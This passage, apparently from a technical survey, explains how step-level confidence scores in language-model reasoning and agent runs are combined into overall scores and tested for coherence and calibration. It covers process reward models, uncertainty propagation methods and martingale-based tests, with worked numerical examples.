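These comparisons use answers instead of probabilities, and a coherent model can give different answers when asked directly and hop by hop. Suppose it gives 0.4 to a first answer that leads to a, and 0.3 to each of two others that both lead to b. Hop by hop, it picks the most likely first answer and ends at a. When asked directly, it should answer b, which has a total probability of 0.6. A disagreement proves incoherence only if the product of the two hop probabilities is above one half. Bottman and colleagues leave combining probabilities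 across hops to future work.

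## Turning step scores into a score for the whole

To choose the best of several attempts, or to decide which ones a person should check, a program needs one score for each whole solution. Five common ways to compute it from the step scores are to multiply them, take the lowest, average them, take their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), or keep only the last.

The rules can rank two solutions differently. Suppose one solution to the pen problem has the three steps given earlier, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Another does the work in eight smaller steps, each with a score of 0.93.

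| Rule | Three steps | Eight steps | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.68 | 0.56 | Three steps |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.93 | Eight steps |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.93 | Eight steps |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0.93 | Eight steps |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.93 | Three steps |

The rules for combining step scores estimate different things. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, the product is the probability that every step is right, and the minimum is an upper limit on that probability. If each score is the probability that a step is right regardless of whether the others are, the average is the expected share of right steps. The geometric mean isn't the probability of any event. The last score is the probability of a right answer only if it takes everything before it into account.

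Formatting can also change the ranking. If the shorter solution gains three lines that restate the problem, each with a score of 1, its average and geometric mean both rise to 0.94 and it overtakes the longer one. Its product and minimum stay the same. But many scorers give even obvious lines slightly less than 1, so extra lines lower the product. Twenty lines at 0.98 bring it down to 0.67, although almost nothing in them could be wrong.

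Averaging also hides a single bad step. If the fourth of the eight steps drops to 0.10, the product falls to 0.06, but the average is still 0.83 and the geometric mean 0.70. The last step's score doesn't change.

### Combining stated confidences

The simplest way to get step scores is to ask the model for them. Miao Xiong and colleagues proposed a multi-step prompt for this in 2024. *Mind the Generation Process* uses a version of this prompt, described earlier, as a baseline. The model splits a problem into steps and rates its confidence in each one, and the paper averages these ratings.

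The baseline did poorly on three open models from 2023 and 2024. On grade-school math problems, it gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one with probability 0.57 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.50, and its calibration error was 0.19 to 0.28. On problems from a 2024 competition for strong high-school students, the calibration error rose to 0.55 to 0.72, and wrong answers usually got higher scores than right ones. That last result is uncertain because the models solved only one to four of the 30 problems (3% to 13%).

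Averaging step confidences could make the overall score overconfident even if each step's confidence is accurate. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each has a 0.95 probability of being right given that the earlier steps are right. The probability that all ten are right is about 0.60, but the average is still 0.95. If few solutions with a wrong step still reach the right answer, the average is far above the true chance of a right answer.

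For FineCE, the method the paper proposes, the researchers instead trained the model to state the share of 30 continuations, from a question or a partial solution, that reached the right answer. Its calibration error on the grade-school problems was between 0.07 and 0.12, and its ranking score was between 0.73 and 0.78. These results don't show that averaging caused the baseline's errors, because FineCE had special training and the baseline had only a prompt. The baseline was also prompted to judge whether a step was correct, but was evaluated on whether the final answer was correct.

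FineCE can also revise an early score using later ones. It samples continuations, scores each at a later point, and takes a weighted average of the original score and the mean of the later scores. With equal weights, a score of 0.9 whose continuations average 0.6 becomes 0.75. For one small model on commonsense questions, looking two points ahead reduced the calibration error of the first score from 0.153 to 0.126. The revision makes sense for scores that predict success, because the chance of success now is the average of the chances after each possible continuation. It would make less sense for scores that estimate whether the current step is correct, since a later mistake doesn't make an earlier step wrong.

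Other systems multiply the step scores. In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026) have a language model judge a chatbot's answers about Vietnamese news articles. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer by generating and answering up to K questions, with a confidence for each. If the product of these confidences is below a threshold, a person reviews the case.

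One question was what type of coins a treasure contained. The chatbot answered that it included silver coins, while the reference also gave their number and dates. The judge's confidences were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the product was about 0.11 and the system flagged the case. At a threshold of 0.4, the minimum and the last score would also have flagged it, but the average (0.50) and geometric mean (0.47) would not have. The human annotators also disagreed about whether the answer was complete.

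With K = 5 and that threshold, the judge GPT-4o mini flagged over 90% of its own wrong labels while sending less than 30% of cases to a person. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged only about 60% of its wrong labels and sent about 45% of cases for review. Dang and colleagues also found that allowing more steps led to more reviews, which they attribute to the model becoming more cautious. Multiplication alone would have the same effect, because a fixed threshold becomes stricter as the judge takes more steps. To keep the product at 0.4, three equal confidences have to be about 0.74 each, but seven have to be about 0.88.

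Both papers also prompt the model for an overall confidence, but neither checks whether it matches the result of combining the model's step confidences by any rule.

### Why the rule depends on what the score means

Process reward models score steps without being prompted for confidence, but their scores can also mean different things. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the product or minimum of the step scores is suitable when each score means "this step is correct", and that the last score is suitable when each score means "the right answer will be reached".

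Suppose the only mistake in a solution is a serious one in the second step. A scorer that judges each step on its own might give 0.99, 0.05, 0.98 and 0.99. The product and the minimum are both about 0.05, which reflects the mistake, while the last score of 0.99 does not. A scorer that predicts whether the solution will succeed might instead give 0.80, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. Here the last score is the most informative, because the effect of the mistake has carried through to the end.

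Taking the product or the minimum of success predictions can also penalize a good solution for a difficult start. Suppose two solutions to the same problem get these scores:

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual method | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Standard method | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

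The model seldom completes the unusual method, so the solution that uses it has a low first score. This time the model did complete the method, and the solution is now very likely to be right. Its last score is 0.97, compared with 0.60 for the other solution. The product and the minimum both rank the other solution higher, because they still include the low first score even though the risk it measured has passed.

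Zhang and colleagues tested the rules by sampling eight solutions to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter math model and picking the one with the highest score. For reward models trained on the success of continuations, using the last step's score led to right answers significantly more often than using the product or the minimum of the step scores. For models trained on step labels from people or a language model judge, the product and the minimum tended to do better than the last score.

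Picking right answers is a poor test of whether a scorer recognizes correct steps, though. With the product rule, the model trained on 860,000 solutions with labels from continuations picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for one trained on human labels. Neither beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. But the model trained on human labels was much better at finding the first faulty step, scoring 56.5 out of 100 against 40.1.

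Some scorers' step scores mainly reflect whether the final answer looks right, whichever rule combines them. In four public reward models, the lowest step score was at the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum equals the last score, and the product depends heavily on it. Most public models also missed errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a well-known model, detected only 14% of these errors on average. A high product from such a scorer therefore doesn't establish a high probability that every step is right.

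How researchers turn continuations into labels also matters. Zhang and colleagues got their best results from continuation data by counting a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer. A step whose continuations each succeed only 10% of the time still passes this test with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, so the label is closer to meaning that the solution can still succeed than that it probably will. For their released models, they kept only solutions for which these labels and a language-model judge's labels put the error in the same place. The smaller released model picked right answers 67.6% of the time with the product rule and scored 73.5 at finding errors.

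The minimum rule can also be used in training. Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest step, and train a scorer using only whether the final answer is right. Their scorer gives each partial solution a probability of containing an error. Using the highest of these as the error probability of the whole solution failed in practice, because the last partial solution includes all the others and the scorer learned to give a meaningful number only for that one.

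They therefore use a weighted average that gives more weight to higher error probabilities. If pₜ is the error probability after step t, its weight is proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so a smaller α gives the highest values more weight. For error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, a plain average is 0.35, while the weighted average is 0.51 when α is 1 and 0.90 when α is 0.1. Every step has some weight, so all of them contribute to training.

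The weakest-link idea doesn't quite fit these training labels. A chain with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, as 66 of the 1,000 attempts at the pen problem did. Training then treats that chain as error-free and lowers the error probability of the faulty step.

### Multiplication and missing steps

Since every step score is at most 1, deleting a step can raise the product of the scores even if the solution gets worse. For example, if each step of an eight-step solution scores 0.93, deleting one step raises the product from 0.56 to 0.60, while the geometric mean stays at 0.93.

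*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how often this changes which solution a program selects. The audit used 32 solutions to each of several hundred math problems, with step scores from seven reward models. Zheng took one high-scoring solution from each set, deleted a step but kept the final answer, rescored the edited copy, and replaced another solution with it. The program then chose among the copy, the original and 30 other solutions.

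For all seven scorers on both sets of problems, selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points across these 14 comparisons and was statistically significant in 11 after correction for multiple tests. In a few cases, the edited copy had replaced the solution that one of the rules would have picked, which forced a change. Without those cases, the average difference was 9.9 points, and all remaining changes were switches to the edited copy.

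The size of the effect depends on the scorer. On grade-school problems, it ranged from 27 points for a small general reward model, which Zheng had adapted to score steps, to less than 1 point for the 7-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues. Excluding forced changes, selection with the latter model changed in 12 of 397 cases under the product and 7 under the geometric mean. On harder problems, it changed in 17 and 11 of 302 cases, respectively. Neither difference was significant on an exact test.

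It is also unclear whether switching to the geometric mean would improve the answers. With the unedited solutions and the same reward model, each rule picked the right answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On the harder set, the product was right 372 times and the geometric mean 369 times. The rules picked different solutions on 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the harder ones, but usually both solutions had the right answer. The audit is therefore a reason to avoid the product when the reasoning has to be complete, but it gives little reason to avoid it when only the answer matters.

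The product also changed its selection more often than the minimum did, by 10.1 points, and more often than the last score did, by 12.7 points. However, a stable selection isn't necessarily a good one, since a rule that always picked the first solution in the list would hardly ever change its selection.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent searches, uses tools or acts in an environment, and each step depends on what came before. Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's confidence in each step can predict the outcome of the whole run. At each step, their agents stated their confidence in the current action and the probability that the run would succeed. The researchers also multiplied the step confidences up to that point.

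They compared these numbers with a baseline that predicts success from the step count alone, using how often other runs that reached the same step went on to succeed.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by looking up documents, with a limit of six steps. The stated chance of success had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.084 for the product and 0.046 for the step count. The product scored highest at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with 0.630, compared with 0.591 for the stated chance and 0.562 for the step count. The stated chance's advantage in ranking and its disadvantage in calibration were both too small to be reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most runs had exactly three steps, so the step count could provide little information.

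The other main experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores such as finding and moving objects. Each run could last up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed the task in 51% of 512 runs, and Llama-3.1-8B in 32% of 416. The table shows calibration error (lower is better) and the ranking score (higher is better).

| | Qwen: calibration error | Qwen: ranking | Llama: calibration error | Llama: ranking |
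|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step count only | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

The step count helps predict success here because successful runs end early and failed ones continue toward the limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Runs that Llama gave a higher chance of success were more likely to fail, so ranking runs by that number was worse than ranking them at random.

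Recalibration, which replaces each stated number with the success rate observed for forecasts of that number, almost eliminated the calibration errors. For Llama, it changed nearly every forecast to 0.11, the success rate across all steps. These forecasts have the lowest calibration error in the table, but they can't be used to tell which runs will fail.

### How far step errors go together

ALFWorld has a built-in planner that computes how many steps remain to the goal, which lets researchers label each step. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right. They compared repeated attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty between games couldn't produce the correlation.

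The correlation depends on what counts as a right step. Under a lenient rule that counts a step as right unless it takes the agent further from the goal, the correlation was 0.035 for Qwen and 0.021 for Llama, and the Llama result could be due to chance. Llama got 96% of steps right under this rule, which leaves few errors to compare. Under a rule that requires progress toward the goal, the correlation was 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama.

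Even weak dependence between steps can have a large effect over many steps. For Qwen under the lenient rule, multiplying the actual frequency of correct steps gives a probability of 0.49 that the first 20 steps are all correct, while the true share was 0.62. For 50 steps, the product was 0.14 and the true share was 0.27. The products are too low, as expected when errors tend to occur together.

Products of stated confidences can also be much too high because overconfidence on each step compounds. Lin and colleagues also gave models chains of four unrelated questions, where success means answering all four correctly. Calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions became errors of 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. For example, a model that states 0.95 for each answer but is right 78% of the time is off by 0.17 on each question. For the whole chain, the product of its stated confidences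 is 0.81 but the true probability of success is about 0.37, an error of 0.44.

In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in single answers had an effect of 0.468, compared with 0.048 for dependence between errors. A formula for combining the same confidences, fitted to past chains, removed most of the error even though it did not account for dependence. Correcting the individual confidences is therefore likely to help more than modeling how errors depend on each other.

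### Late overconfidence

In the document-search experiment, Qwen's stated chance of success was on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Between those steps, its average estimate fell only from about 49% to about 45%, while the success rate among the runs still going fell from 66% to 13%. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step.

Combining all steps in one calibration test can hide such errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 0.5 chance of success, but 65% of runs succeed when the forecast is made at an early step and only 35% when it is made at a late step. With equal numbers of early and late forecasts, the overall success rate is 50% and the calibration error is zero, although each group is off by 15 points. In the actual data, recalibrating all steps together reduced the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence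 almost unchanged.

All four models were overconfident in late steps, although they differed in early ones. On the same 300 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step, by 25 points early and 61 points late, though the late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. In ALFWorld, Qwen was underconfident by 12 points in the first ten steps and overconfident by 42 points in the last ten. Llama's overconfidence grew from 30 to 83 points between the same steps.

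An agent's confidence in its current action and its forecast for the whole run can be wrong in opposite directions. In the last ten steps of ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence was 31 points too low, while its forecast was 42 points too high. A researcher therefore could not learn how to correct one by recalibrating the other.

These experiments also partly show whether a model's overall confidence follows from its step confidences. In the last quarter of the document-search runs, the product of Qwen's step confidences was below the actual success rate on average, while its stated chance of success was above it, so the overall number didn't follow the product. The gap isn't necessarily incoherent, since a run with a wrong step can still succeed. The comparison also doesn't show whether the overall number is closer to the minimum or the average of the step confidences.

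In ALFWorld, Qwen's first error came about a third of the way through a run on average, and its stated confidence in that action was 0.86. In 60% of runs with an error, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before. Only 10% of them succeeded, because undoing the damage had used up too many of the 50 steps. A score for a run with a step limit has to account for the steps used in recovery as well as the chance that the agent will correct its mistakes.

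### Carrying uncertainty forward

Some methods keep track of how doubt passes from one step to the next instead of combining the scores at the end. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each decision into an intrinsic part and an inherited part. The intrinsic part is the uncertainty that remains once all earlier decisions are fixed. The inherited part is how much the decision depends on which earlier decisions the agent happened to make:

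H(decision) = H(decision given earlier decisions) + I(decision; earlier decisions)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and I is mutual information, the reduction in entropy from learning the earlier decisions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two web pages, and each page leads with certainty to a different answer. Before the agent chooses a page, the answer has one bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin toss. All of that uncertainty is inherited from the choice of page, because the answer has no intrinsic uncertainty once the page is open. If both pages led to the same answer, the inherited uncertainty would be zero.

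Calculating the inherited part exactly would require following every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, follows one of them, and checks how much the others differ from it in meaning. The more they differ, the more uncertainty the step passes on.

Adding these amounts over a run creates a length problem similar to the product's, because longer runs accumulate more uncertainty. Duan and colleagues therefore divide the total by a quantity that grows with the number of steps and the share of inherited uncertainty. They tested the method on operating-system tasks and multi-hop questions, where it ranked successful and failed runs 2.3 to 11 percentage points better than existing single-answer measures did when combined across steps.

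UProp's score sums uncertainty across steps, so it isn't a probability of success. An agent may have many equally good ways to proceed, which gives it high entropy but little risk. The sum also counts shared uncertainty more than once. In the example with two web pages, the first decision contributes one bit and the answer contributes another, although the agent made only one uncertain choice. The score can help rank runs, but nobody can check whether it is coherent with a stated answer probability.

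A later method keeps the score on a probability scale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, designed it for groups of agents that pass messages to each other, but it also works for a single chain. Let uₜ be the probability that step t introduces an error of its own, and a the probability that it accepts an error from the step before instead of catching it. The probability rₜ that the result of step t is wrong is then:

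rₜ = 1 − (1 − uₜ) × (1 − a × rₜ₋₁)

Suppose the three steps in the pen problem have error probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. If a is 1, earlier errors are always carried forward, and the final result is right with probability 0.684, the product of the three steps' probabilities of being correct. If a is 0.8, the probability of an error is 0.10 after step 1, 0.264 after step 2 and 0.251 after step 3, so the final result is right with probability 0.749, close to the 0.75 in the original example. If a is 0, every earlier error is caught, and only the last step's own error probability counts. The formula moves from the product rule to the last-step rule as the chance of catching errors grows.

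The probability of accepting a wrong message, a, is hard to estimate because nobody knows during a run which messages are wrong. Liu and colleagues have the model report how far it accepted each message and use that number as a. They also assume that new errors occur independently of inherited ones, which is doubtful when a misreading affects several steps.

The method usually improved on the scores it started from. It raised the ranking score of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.600 to 0.791 when four agents worked in sequence on medical questions. But it lowered the ranking score of Gemma 3 12B's token probabilities from 0.535 to 0.498 on grade-school math with a different arrangement of agents.

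Neither method keeps track of alternative answers. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on a set of candidate answers with a probability for each. Suppose an agent gives Roosevelt 0.9 and Truman 0.1 as the president when the war ended, and then finds a document that would be 20 times as likely if Truman were the answer as if Roosevelt were. The new weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so Truman's probability becomes 2.0 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69. An agent that had passed on only "Roosevelt, 90%" could lower its confidence but would have no record of which answer to switch to.

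LProp uses a small trained network to estimate these factors from the language model's internal states and the new evidence, instead of calculating them with Bayes' theorem. In all eight combinations of model and task that Shi and colleagues tested, LProp separated right answers from wrong ones better than UProp and three other methods. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, the ranking scores were 0.796 for LProp and 0.558 for UProp. Part of this advantage may come from training, because LProp learns from examples with known answers, while UProp relies on sampling.

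## How confidence in the answer moves during reasoning

A model may give the answer 5 a probability of 0.60, write another step, and then give the same answer 0.90. This can be coherent, because the step may have confirmed the answer. But if the probability would rise on average across the steps the model might write next, it should already be higher than 0.60.

Suppose the next step is a check that the model expects to succeed with probability 0.5. It will give 5 a probability of 0.90 if the check succeeds and 0.30 if it fails. By the law of total probability:

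P(5 is right) = P(success) × P(5 is right given success) + P(failure) × P(5 is right given failure) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

If the result of the check is the only new information, the model's confidence after the check will be one of the two conditional probabilities. Its present confidence must therefore equal their average, weighted by the probability it assigns to each result. The same argument applies at every later step, so its present confidence must also equal the average of its possible confidences at the end of the chain, weighted in the same way. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount after the next bet is the amount the gambler has now.

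The attempts at the pen problem have this property too. The chance of reaching the right answer starts at 0.75. After the first step, it rises to 0.82 in the 900 attempts where that step is correct and falls to 0.12 in the other 100, 12 of which recover. The average is still 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.75.

The average of later confidences has to be weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose a coherent but overly cautious model gives 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time. As evidence comes in, its confidence will usually rise, even though its own probabilities imply no change on average. A steady drift therefore means that the model is either incoherent or poorly calibrated. A coherent model could produce any single sequence of confidences, except one that moves away from 0 or 1, so a test needs many questions or many attempts.

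### The Martingale Score

To look for predictable changes, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to pairs of beliefs before and after a step of reasoning:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the beliefs form a martingale. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.10, the expected change in one step is 0.06 higher for a belief of 0.8 than for a belief of 0.2. The score excludes the constant, so it would not detect a model that raises every belief by the same amount.

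In the experiments, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and whether a conference would accept a paper. They used either a chain of thought or a debate between two copies of the same model. Each model ran with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for its existing belief.

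The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and about 0.10 for opinions. The reported average for paper reviews is 0.086, but that figure matches the data only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. With their signs, the average is 0.057. All three negative scores came from models instructed to argue for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. Debate reduced entrenchment, and none of the 18 debate scores for forecasting was statistically distinguishable from zero.

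On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also had less accurate forecasts. With chain of thought, a score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse than 0.25. Excessive caution at the start is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drift, since an overly cautious model should become more accurate as its confidence rises. He et al. didn't find the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

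The beliefs in this study are GPT-4o's estimates, not the models' own confidences. GPT-4o rated how probable the claim was before the first step of each chain and again after every step. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people and three other models. But it received the whole chain at once, so it had access to later steps when rating earlier ones, although the prompt told it to consider only the steps so far.

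A judge that sees how the reasoning ends could produce a positive score without any entrenchment. Suppose a coherent belief starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. If the judge shifts its rating of the starting belief toward the ending, to 0.45 or 0.55, the higher starting ratings will always be followed by a rise and the lower ones by a fall. Random errors have the opposite effect, because a belief that the judge rates too high will tend to fall at the next rating. The small positive scores are evidence of predictable changes, but they don't show how much of the pattern comes from the models.

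### Answering the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property without a judge in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question several times in a row, and after each answer they read the probability of every option for the next answer. Because the model wrote the earlier answers itself, averaging over many runs gives the expectation implied by its own probabilities.

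In Kim and colleagues' example, the average probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Adding five independently generated answers from the model to the prompt removed most of this drift. They note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. For example, predictable rises in some runs could cancel predictable falls in others. The test also concerns which option the model will write next, so passing it wouldn't show that the probabilities are good estimates of which option is right.

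### Training scores to predict later scores

Reward models, which score a language model's responses, usually learn from the score after the last token. Their scores in the middle of a response are close to noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained every intermediate score to predict the final one.

The method adds a penalty for the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score. If responses with a certain beginning end with scores of 2 and 6 equally often, the intermediate score with the smallest expected penalty is 4, their average. Another penalty keeps each score close to the next. If each score is set to the best prediction of the next one, working backward from the end of the response, the scores form a martingale.

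A reward model based on Qwen3-32B improved from 60.1% to 88.9% accuracy at picking the better of two responses from their first halves. Its accuracy on full responses stayed about the same, at 93.6%. The scores were still only approximately coherent, because high intermediate scores tended to be followed by further rises, the same pattern that gives a positive Martingale Score.

These scores are worse for judging single steps than scores from models trained on step labels. Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on math solutions, scored 44.9 out of 100 at finding the first faulty step, while the smaller model from Zhang and colleagues scored 73.5.

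### Reading confidence after each step

Researchers usually track a model's confidence in its answer by cutting off its reasoning after a step, adding text that ends the reasoning and requests an answer, and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. Repeating this after every step shows how the confidence changes. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations.

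Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to study three open reasoning models on math, logic and science problems. Confidence often jumped in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition math problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump usually came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. After the jump, the models often kept checking and questioning their answer, but it rarely changed.

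Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Theater* that whether a model settles on an answer early depends on the difficulty of the question. They compared forced answers and probes with a monitor, another language model that read the chain so far and reported whether the chain had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the monitor started near chance and improved together.

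Scalena and colleagues instead found that the model family mattered more than the task. This may be because they dropped every question that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found that answers settled earliest.

Some models settle on an answer late in their reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models mainly on commonsense and analytical questions, where chain of thought usually helps little. Distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's reasoning, changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply at the last step, while the instruction-tuned models' confidence was mostly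 flat except on harder questions.

### Why the final answer's probability rises

Most of these studies track confidence in the answer that the model eventually gives, which nobody knows until the end. A rise from 0.5 to nearly 1 is therefore not necessarily a sign of growing overconfidence.

Suppose a coherent reasoner gives the answers 5 and 6 a probability of 0.5 each, and its next step will settle the question. Half the time, its probability for 5 rises to 1, and half the time it falls to 0. The average is still 0.5, as the martingale property requires. But a researcher who plots only the probability of the final answer, whichever it turns out to be, will see it rise from 0.5 to 1 every time.

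The size of this effect depends on the initial probabilities. If the reasoner starts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and ends up certain of one answer, it will end at answer i with probability pᵢ. The average starting probability of its final answer is therefore:

p₁² + p₂² + ...

Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two answers and ends on each at those rates. The final answer's starting probability then averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so its probability rises by 0.42 on average to reach 1. With four equally likely options, it rises from 0.25 to 1. To test for incoherence, researchers need to choose an answer before the reasoning begins, such as "5" or the model's initial favorite, and track its probability whether or not the model ends on it.

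Scalena and colleagues strengthened the selection by keeping only chains in which confidence rose by at least 0.5 from start to finish, so every average path in their data must rise. This filter doesn't force the jumps to be sharp, but sharp jumps are also compatible with coherence. For a martingale, the expected sum of the squared changes in a claim's probability p equals the expected fall in p × (1 − p). A single jump from 0.5 to 0 or 1 has a squared change of 0.25, which matches the fall in p × (1 − p) from 0.25 to 0. A model whose confidence swings back and forth between 0.2 and 0.8 without getting closer to an answer shows more movement than coherence allows.

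Selection also explains part of Nikulkov's results. Intermediate scores started too low for responses that people preferred and too high for those they rejected. A coherent score would show the same pattern, because the researcher sorts the responses using information that becomes clear only later.

A coherent model could also produce the equal rise in confidence for right and wrong answers reported in *The Cost of Reasoning*. Suppose a coherent and calibrated model always starts evenly split between two answers and finishes with 0.9 in one of them. Its confidence in the final answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in every case, including the 10% in which that answer is wrong. To detect overconfidence, a researcher has to check whether wrong answers are more common than the final confidence implies.

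### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Yoon and colleagues made this comparison on trivia questions by cutting each chain at every tenth of its length and asking the model for an answer and a confidence. The stated confidence of reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned. The calibration of models without reasoning training did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse. With their full chains, the six reasoning models were better calibrated than their counterparts without reasoning training in 33 of 36 comparisons across six sets of questions.

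The improvement seems to come from considering alternatives. Editing one reasoning model's chains to leave only the steps that supported its final answer raised its calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only the part where the model assessed its own confidence raised the error to 0.063. Making the model continue reasoning after it had finished brought no consistent gain.

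Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Multiple Choice Questions*. They compared direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought in seven models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, and measured confidence by token probability. Confidence rose after reasoning, and it rose more for wrong answers, although these started lower and so had more room to rise. Calibration error increased in five of the seven models.

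In all seven models, calibration error was higher with reasoning than without it on questions where the model gave the same answer both ways. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.06 to 0.21. Selection can't explain this increase, because the two sets of answers are identical and equally accurate; reasoning made the models' confidence match that accuracy less closely.

Much of the disagreement comes from how confidence is measured, because token probability depends heavily on the preceding text. *The Cost of Reasoning* tests this by masking every mention of the predicted answer in the chain of thought and measuring that answer's probability again. On a ranking score where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, token probability scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised the score with reasoning to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

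| Study | Models | Confidence readout | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Trained to reason | Stated | Better calibration |
| Yoon and colleagues | Not trained to reason | Stated | No consistent improvement |
| Fu and colleagues | Not trained to reason | Token probability | Worse calibration in five of seven models |
| *The Cost of Reasoning* | Vision-language model | Token probability | Worse ranking of right and wrong answers |
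| *The Cost of Reasoning* | Vision-language model | Agreement among samples | Better ranking on three of four tasks |

The model also matters. Yoon and colleagues used the same readout and questions for reasoning and ordinary models and got different trends. But reasoning training doesn't fix the problem with token probability. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, the problem also appeared in a reasoning-trained version of the vision-language model, and it was more severe on most tasks.

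The effect of reasoning also depends on the task. With reasoning, agreement among samples became a worse guide to correctness for identifying pet breeds from photos, where accuracy fell slightly. It became a much better guide on visual math problems, where reasoning improved accuracy.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes early commitment as a possible mechanism for overconfidence. In its model, the reasoner picks an answer at the start and then writes text that supports it. Its confidence depends on how much of the text agrees with the answer, so confidence can grow as the chain gets longer while the chance of being right stays the same. Such a reasoner would violate the martingale property if it could predict the rise. However, the link between supporting text and confidence is an assumption, and the proof sketch shows only that expected confidence doesn't fall.

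Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In nearly every test, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Kumaran found the same pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models.

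This is consistent with the poor results for token probability in *The Cost of Reasoning*, because Kumaran's four models had written no chain of thought that could reveal the answer. But it makes stated confidence during reasoning harder to interpret. When confidence rises, the model may have found evidence for its answer or only become more willing to stand by it.

### When the answer does not rest on the written steps

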